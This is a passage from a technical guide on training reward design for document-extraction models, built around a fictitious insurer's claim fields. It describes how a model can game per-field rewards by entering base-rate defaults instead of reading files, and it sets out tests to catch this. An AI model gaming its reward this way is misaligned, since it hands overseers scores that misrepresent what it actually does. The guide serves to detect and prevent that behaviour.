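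Normalising each field separately would remove the protection from the start, because the clause would again have its own divisor. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would not help either, because the division cancels the rescaling. Subtracting only the average preserves the penalty, but the full-model collapse occurred with that kind of update.

If all eight records have "unsure" in the clause field, their total scores may still differ because of other fields, but those differences don't show whether a clause would have been right.

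### A value and a confidence for every field

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The model always gives a value and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probabilities. If the value is right with probability q, the expected score is highest when c equals q, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The first term rewards correct values, and α sets its weight.

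The reward needs that first term because a model can give a wrong answer and accurately report low confidence in it. The table shows the expected score when the model accurately reports its chance of being correct.

| Chance that the value is right | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

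With α = 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right could raise its score from 0.79 to 1 by entering a value it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With α = 1, a value reported at zero confidence scores 1 whether it is right or wrong, so a model that reports zero confidence gains nothing by finding the right value more often. If α is above 1, a right value scores more than a wrong one at every level of confidence. With α = 2, scores run from 0 to 3, and the insurer can divide them by 3 if the grader requires scores between 0 and 1.

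The insurer applies the answering threshold only when it uses the model. With a penalty of 3, it would accept values with a confidence above 0.75 and send the rest to a reviewer. If reviews became cheaper, it could raise the threshold without retraining. Applying the threshold during training would bring back the original problem. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below 0.75 the same score, and the learned confidence ended at 0.7499, just inside the range where equal scores left the model nothing more to learn.

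Both models were trained with α = 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions. Coverage is the share of easy questions on which the reported confidence exceeded the 82% threshold.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 1.5B after training (three runs) | 0.78–0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 7B after training (one run) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

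All three measures improved together, whereas the penalty with an option to decline had stopped the model from answering the same kind of easy questions. However, a small added component calculated each model's confidence from its internal state after it read the question, so the confidence wasn't part of the written answer. A customer whose grader receives only the output would have to ask the model to include a confidence number in the record, which these experiments didn't test. Che and colleagues also cite evidence that the confidence models state in words reflects how committed they are to an answer more than whether it is right, and a model that has learned to always answer "absent" would be very committed to that answer.

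The closest predecessor to Che and colleagues' work is *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which also trains models on correctness plus a Brier score for reported confidence and proves that the best policy is both accurate and calibrated. Che and colleagues add the condition on α and explain why learning a confidence avoids the collapse. For GRPO, they recommend subtracting only the group's average, because dividing by the standard deviation slightly distorts the incentive to report honestly. This distortion shrinks as groups get larger.

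The reported confidence is also the chance of matching the reference, which may differ from the chance of being right. Che and colleagues checked 3,600 graded answers by hand and found that the grader had rejected correct answers to 5% to 13% of the hard questions, often because the wording differed. If an insurer's reference records were inconsistent, a model trained on them would report low confidence in correct values.

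### Calibrated guesses

Confidence is calibrated if, for example, values reported with a confidence of 0.70 are right 70% of the time. If "absent" is correct for 70% of claims, a model that always enters "absent" with a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't use the claims' contents. The table compares it with two fictitious models that are right on 80% of claims and are also perfectly calibrated. The insurer accepts entries with a confidence above 0.75.

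| Reports on 1,000 claims | Score with α = 2 | Claims sent to review | Errors among accepted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "absent" at 0.70 on all | 2.19 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Various values, all at 0.80 | 2.44 | 0 | 200 |
| Various values, 600 at 0.95 and 400 at 0.575 | 2.47 | 400 | 30 |

Only the third model helps the insurer decide which claims to check. Reviewing 400 claims would catch 170 of its 200 errors. But its score is barely higher than the second model's, so the reward does little to train a model to identify doubtful claims.

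The combined reward doesn't discourage guessing "absent" either. For any α of at least 1, the expected score rises with the chance of being right, so a model that can't read the field still scores best on average by entering the most common value. The improvement is that an honest confidence score would show that the guess has only a 70% chance of being right.

Calibrated confidence is less useful on the injury field. A model that always enters "no" with a confidence of 0.95 passes a 75% threshold on every claim and misses every injury. Its Brier error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, slightly lower than the 0.05 that the 7-billion-parameter model reached after training. A designer should therefore compare each field's Brier error with q(1 − q), where q is the default's base rate, and check whether confidence is lower on claims that report an injury.

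### Estimating confidence outside the model

An insurer can also keep the training reward unchanged and estimate confidence afterwards. Che and colleagues note that such methods also avoid the collapse, because the model cannot decline to answer during training. The simplest method is to extract each record several times and measure how often the values agree, much as Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice. Agreement is misleading when a model has learned to fill in a default value, because its extractions then nearly always agree, whether or not the claim cites a clause.

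A more reliable approach is to estimate separately how likely an entry is to be right, using claims with known reference values. The insurer could group these claims by signs such as whether the file contains a coverage letter, how legible the pages are and whether repeated extractions agree, then calculate how often the entry is right in each group. Even if the model enters "absent" on every claim, this would show which kinds of claim it gets right more often.

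Estimates of this kind need correction on held-out data, even with larger models. Che and colleagues' confidence component fitted its calibration data about nine times more closely on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. But before the main training, it put only 42% of the larger model's easy questions above the threshold. It ranked questions by difficulty better on the larger model, but the probabilities it assigned were no more accurate.

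The amount of labelled data limits how precise the correction can be. If 190 of 200 accepted entries are right, the 95% interval around the estimated accuracy is roughly 92% to 98%. That may be precise enough for currencies, but a 99% review threshold for injuries needs far more data, especially because a sample of 1,000 claims contains only about 50 injuries.

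## Checking whether the tuned model reads the document

The insurer's tuned model could have got its score by reading coverage letters or by learning how often each clause occurs. The easiest checks need only the model's saved entries and the reference records, so a reviewer should start with those. The others take more work because they require running the model again on claims that the insurer has altered.

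### Accuracy above the blind guess

The reviewer first converts each field's accuracy into the share of the possible improvement over the default that the model achieved:

(accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

Always entering the default gives 0, and a perfect model gets 1.

| Field | Base rate of default | Reading model's accuracy | Reading model, above blind guess | Shortcut model, above blind guess |
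|---|---|---|---|---|
| currency | 90% | 99% | 0.90 | 0 |
| injury_reported | 95% | 97% | 0.40 | 0 |
| incident_date | about 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| exclusion_clause | 70% | 80% | 0.33 | 0 |

The reading model's raw accuracy is 17 points higher on injuries than on exclusions, but the adjusted figures are close and both are low.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise. On 1,000 test claims, an injury accuracy of 97% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, so the adjusted figure of 0.40 has a margin of about 0.2.

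The measure can also undervalue a useful model. A model that finds 80% of injuries and wrongly reports an injury on 10% of the other claims has an accuracy of 89.5% and an adjusted score of −1.1. But at the earlier costs of $600 for a missed injury and $15 for a false one, its mistakes cost about $7 per claim, compared with $30 for always entering "no".

The first-page model scores 0.27 on the exclusion field without using the coverage letter. To correct for this, the reviewer can use the most common value for each combination of branch and cause of damage as the baseline. That baseline is right on 78% of claims, so the reading model, which is right on 80%, scores only 0.09.

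### Counting the values the model enters

Next, the reviewer compares how often the model enters each value with how often that value is correct. The shortcut model enters "absent" on 100% of claims, but "absent" is correct on only 70%. With the same comparison, a reviewer would have noticed that two of the three trained models in Vosoughi and colleagues' checklists marked an enlarged heart on every X-ray.

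A model can match the frequencies of the correct values by guessing at random in the right proportions, so the reviewer also needs the recall for each rare value. *From Recognition to Reasoning* reports that models often enter USD when a receipt shows only "$", without using the seller's address to recognise Canadian or Australian dollars. This error would lower recall on those two currencies.

The next table breaks down the exclusion field in the fictitious training run described earlier, with an invented halfway point.

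| Per 1,000 claims | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause cited, model enters the right one | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Clause cited, model enters a wrong one | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Clause cited, model enters "absent" | 150 | 240 | 300 |
| No clause, model enters "absent" | 390 | 590 | 700 |
| No clause, model invents one | 310 | 110 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | 45% | 62% | 70% |
| **Recall on cited clauses** | 20% | 10% | 0% |

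Accuracy above the blind guess rises too, from −0.83 to 0, so that measure alone would not reveal the decline in recall.

Balanced accuracy, a common remedy for skewed data, averages the recall on claims with a clause and the recall on claims without one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) shows why raw accuracy needs correcting. A language model that received no images scored 91.8% on questions about X-rays in which every finding was present, but 46.4% on a set with a nearly even mix of answers. But in the insurer's table, balanced accuracy also rises, from 38% to 50%, because the early model invents so many clauses. The geometric mean of the two recalls, which *TADDLE* (2026) uses to evaluate detectors of poor peer reviews, falls from 0.33 to 0.29 and then to 0.

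### Blank documents

The reviewer can then run the model on blank pages. If it enters "USD" and "no", it is guessing, at least when it has nothing to read. The exclusion field is less informative because a blank page cites no exclusion, so null is correct under the original schema. If the schema had a separate status for "no letter", "absent" would be wrong.

Removing only the coverage letter is a more precise test. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, sorts answers by whether the model is right only with the image, only without it, both times or neither. Answers can be sorted the same way with and without the letter. On claims that cite a clause, a model that reads the letter should be right only when the letter is included, while a model that relies on the first page is right just as often without it.

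Accuracy without the input needs a correction for guessing. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance score c from both accuracies before dividing:

(accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

Before this correction, a model appeared to keep 83% of its accuracy on one visual benchmark and 85% on another. The corrected figures were 27% and 66%.

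A model may answer correctly without the document because the prompt contains the necessary information, rather than because it is guessing from base rates. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without seeing the image, in some cases for this reason. An insurer should check its own prompts for clues such as a branch code in the file name that reveals the currency.

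Testing a model on a blank page shows what it enters without evidence, which may differ from what it does with a full file. When given no image, Gemma-4-26B, one of Lotfinia and colleagues' systems, declined every question about whether a finding was present. When given random noise, every answer it gave to these questions was "no", but it did use the image when given a real X-ray.

The result also depends on how the input is blanked. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), none of five models ever chose "unknown" when the image was missing, but two chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) left its fine-tuned models out of this test because training on unevenly distributed answers can change what a model answers without an image.

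Ye and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a gray rectangle, then tested it with the real diagrams. This produced 52% of the improvement from training with the diagrams, and 78% for a 7-billion-parameter model. An insurer that can afford a second training run could train a copy on blanked claims. If the copy does almost as well as the tuned model on real claims, most of the tuned model's gain came from something other than learning to read.

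### Swapped documents

A swap test checks whether the model's entries fit their own claims better than they fit other claims. In the version that takes the least compute, the reviewer shuffles the saved entries among the claims and grades them again without running the model.

| Exclusion field | Own claims | Shuffled among all claims | Shuffled within branch and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | 70% | 70% | 70% |
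| First-page model | 78% | 43% | 78% |
| Reading model | 80% | 44% | 61% |

These figures are calculated for the fictitious claims, on the assumption that the reading model is right on 80% of claims with a clause and 80% of those without, enters "absent" when it misses a clause, and tends to invent the clause that usually goes with the cause. Shuffling among all claims identifies the shortcut model but makes the first-page model look like the reading model. Shuffling within each branch and cause distinguishes those two.

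The reviewer can test directly whether the model uses the letter by replacing it with one from another claim. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with X-rays, using one replacement with the same correct answer as the original and one with the opposite answer. Four systems changed 48% to 60% of their originally correct answers when the replacement had the opposite answer, and 18% to 26% when it had the same answer. A fifth, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers varied with the image but depended little on what it showed.

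Random swaps are harder to interpret because an unchanged answer may be correct. If 70% of claims have no exclusion, "absent" is the correct entry for both claims in 49% of random pairs. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of medical images by Zafar, Murali and Vashist that shares its title with the bank-check study, used random swaps to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning on images. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, while the share of answers that changed with the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

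On one of the study's four benchmarks, the drop in accuracy from swapping images grew from 9 to 17 points, which suggests the model used the image more. But the share of answers that changed fell from 43% to 29%, which suggests the opposite. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so some of this may be noise.

### Editing one stated value

In an edit test, the reviewer changes "clause 14" to "clause 9" wherever the letter mentions it. The model's entry should change to clause 9, and the other fields should stay the same. Deleting the exclusion is a weaker test because the correct entry becomes "absent", which a guessing model enters anyway. Adding an exclusion to a letter that had none is much harder to pass by guessing.

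A search found no edit test on an extraction model trained with per-field credit. The closest is in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025), which replaced the figures that answered 99 questions about company filings. Answers matched the new figures 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when the original figures reappeared as decoys, for example as the previous year's result. The models received the relevant passage directly, so these results are weak evidence of whether they would find a letter thirty pages into a file.

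Models can do much worse when the edit makes the correct answer an unusual one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. A 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly for 138 of the original images, and for 131 of those it gave the same answer after the edit.

Text recognition can cause a similar error on scanned pages. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes page images, turned "ayreadl" into "already". Correcting a misspelling may be harmless, so the insurer should test with values that could occur, such as another valid clause number. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), which tests transcription of Ancient Greek, alters the text before turning it into an image, so the altered text is the correct transcription. This would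 also work for scanned claims.

Any edit may change the output just because the file looks different. *LexFlip* (2026), a test of whether automatic measures notice changes in legal meaning, therefore recommends a control that changes the wording but not the meaning. The insurer could rephrase the sentence that cites clause 14 and check that the entry stays the same. It should also read the edited letters for contradictions. If a letter still describes a gradual leak but cites a clause about theft, "unsure" would be a reasonable entry from a model that read it carefully.

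### Matched pairs and the Youden index

A matched pair is two documents that are alike except in one field. The insurer can create a pair by editing a claim, or find two real claims that match on branch, cause and every other field except the exclusion. It then runs the model on both claims and checks whether the model reports an exclusion only on the claim that has one.

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here, sensitivity is how often the model reports an exclusion when the claim has one, and specificity is how often it enters "absent" when the claim has none. On matched pairs, the index equals the score used for the X-ray checklists, which is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong.

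| Model, on 100 pairs | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| First-page model | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.60 |

The last row assumes independent errors. The first-page model scores 0 because both claims in a pair have the same branch and cause, so it gives them the same answer.

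To check whether the model names the right clause, which the index doesn't show, the reviewer can use pairs that cite different clauses and count how often the model gets both right. Ye and colleagues call this measure pair accuracy. A model that gives the same answer to both always scores 0.

Ye and colleagues' results are a good reason to run the pair test before training and at several checkpoints. In two long runs on geometry problems, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but pair accuracy on plots that differed in one point's coordinates fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

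Real pairs match only on what the insurer has recorded. If files with exclusions also tend to be longer, a model could score above 0 by responding to length. Edited pairs avoid this problem, but the edits may leave their own traces. The index also combines missed and invented exclusions, so the reviewer should report both rates alongside it.

The insurer can also train on edited pairs of files, one with an exclusion and one without. Always entering "absent" is right half the time on these pairs, and guessing from the first page does no better. The pairs balance the two answers within every branch and cause, which is hard to do with ordinary resampling. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model partly on pairs of coordinate plots where the answer depended on finding a particular point. Its accuracy on plots with more points than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Copies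 of the model trained on gray images gained almost nothing. The plots were artificial, so the gain on insurance files could be much smaller.

### What hosted training logs can show

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closing, reports the mean reward on the training batch and on a validation set. The training figure fluctuates because each batch contains different examples, so the validation figure is more useful for comparing steps. But both come from the customer's grader, and both can rise while a model learns to output default values.

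Some failures do show up in the logs. *From Recognition to Reasoning* reports that the reward for a 2-billion-parameter model rose and then dropped sharply around step 220. The model finished with an F1 of 0.447, down from 0.650 before reinforcement learning. A flat reward curve can also hide improvement. In Ye and colleagues' training on coordinate plots, the reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on denser plots kept rising until step 75.

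OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, so the validation set partly determines which models the customer can choose from. Suppose one checkpoint finds half the clauses and correctly enters "absent" on 75% of the other claims, while a later checkpoint always enters "absent".

| Score on the exclusion field | 30% of claims cite a clause | 50% of claims cite a clause |
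|---|---|---|
| Finds half of the clauses | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| Always enters "absent" | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With the natural mix, the service would rank the guessing checkpoint higher and might discard the other. The balanced set reverses the order. The early checkpoints in the earlier table would still do poorly on the balanced set, because they invent too many clauses. The insurer needs a separate test set with the natural mix to estimate how many mistakes the model will make in use.

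If the customer combines several graders, OpenAI reports the mean for each one, so a separate grader for each field gives more informative logs than a single program that returns only the record's average. The insurer could add a grader that gives a point only for a correctly named clause, with a weight close to 0 so that it hardly affects training. In the fictitious run, this grader's mean on the natural mix would fall from 0.06 to 0 while the main exclusion grader's mean rose from 0.45 to 0.70.

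OpenAI also saves the model's outputs at each validation step, so the customer can count values and calculate recall for every step. The validation file can hold at most 1,000 examples. With the natural mix, about 50 of them report an injury, and a measured recall of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. With 500 injury claims, the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%.

The logs also include the average number of reasoning tokens, which the model generates before it answers. If this average falls while the exclusion score rises, the model may have stopped searching the file, or it may be searching more efficiently. An edit test can help distinguish these explanations.

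The published metrics don't show how often the samples for one document disagree on a particular field. In Vosoughi and colleagues' training, rewards differed within 42% to 48% of the sample groups for two common findings, but within only 2% to 4% for three others. The trained models almost never marked the rarest findings. A customer can estimate how often samples disagree on each field by sampling several records per claim from a saved checkpoint.

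### Finding the cause of a failed test

Before changing the grader, the insurer should have someone read the files on which the model and the reference record disagree. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in a similar way when they built ExtractBench. If more than one reading of a field was defensible, they attributed the disagreement to the schema and made the field's description more precise. If only one was, they treated the disagreement as a model's error and had a reviewer determine the value from the page.

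Missing reference values need care. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) treat an unlabelled item as absent only if the source explicitly marks it as absent or has exhaustive labels. Otherwise, they mark it as unknown and leave it out of training. An insurer could similarly leave the exclusion field ungraded on old claims if its staff didn't always record exclusions.

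Blanks can also come from software errors. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), which extracts 53 fields from reports on sarcoma cases, allows three attempts at each value and logs any field that still fails validation. It separately records values that the text doesn't mention, so they aren't confused with validation failures.

Too many blanks may also be a sign of poor reading. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model missed 849 values and invented 248. The paper's reward gives 0.3 for a correct blank, 0 for a missed value and −0.5 for an invented one. Under these rules, a model that reads printed values perfectly should fill in a field when the receipt has at least a 44% chance of containing the value. If its readings earn only half a point on average, the threshold rises to 62%. Better reading would therefore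 reduce the blanks without any change to the reward.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters "absent" on nearly every claim, even after an edit adds a clause | It hasn't learned to read the field | Give it supervised examples with clauses, then train on edited pairs and subtract each value's base rate from its score |
| The clause fits the cause of damage but doesn't follow edits to the letter | It reads only the first page | Train on pairs with the same first page, and require the paragraph that states the decision |
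| Errors cluster on files with missing pages or on which reviewers disagree | The document doesn't settle the value | Add "no letter" and "possible", accept every defensible value, and give credit for "unsure" |
| Entries follow edits but differ from the original references, and reviewers agree with the model | The reference records are wrong | Correct them, leave unknown values ungraded, and keep penalties low until then |
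| The model enters "unsure" on easy claims that it gets right when it has to answer | It abstains too much | Reduce the penalty or the credit for "unsure", or ask for a value with a confidence |
| The model finds more clauses but also invents many | Rare values earn too much | Reduce the extra credit and use a training mix closer to real claims |
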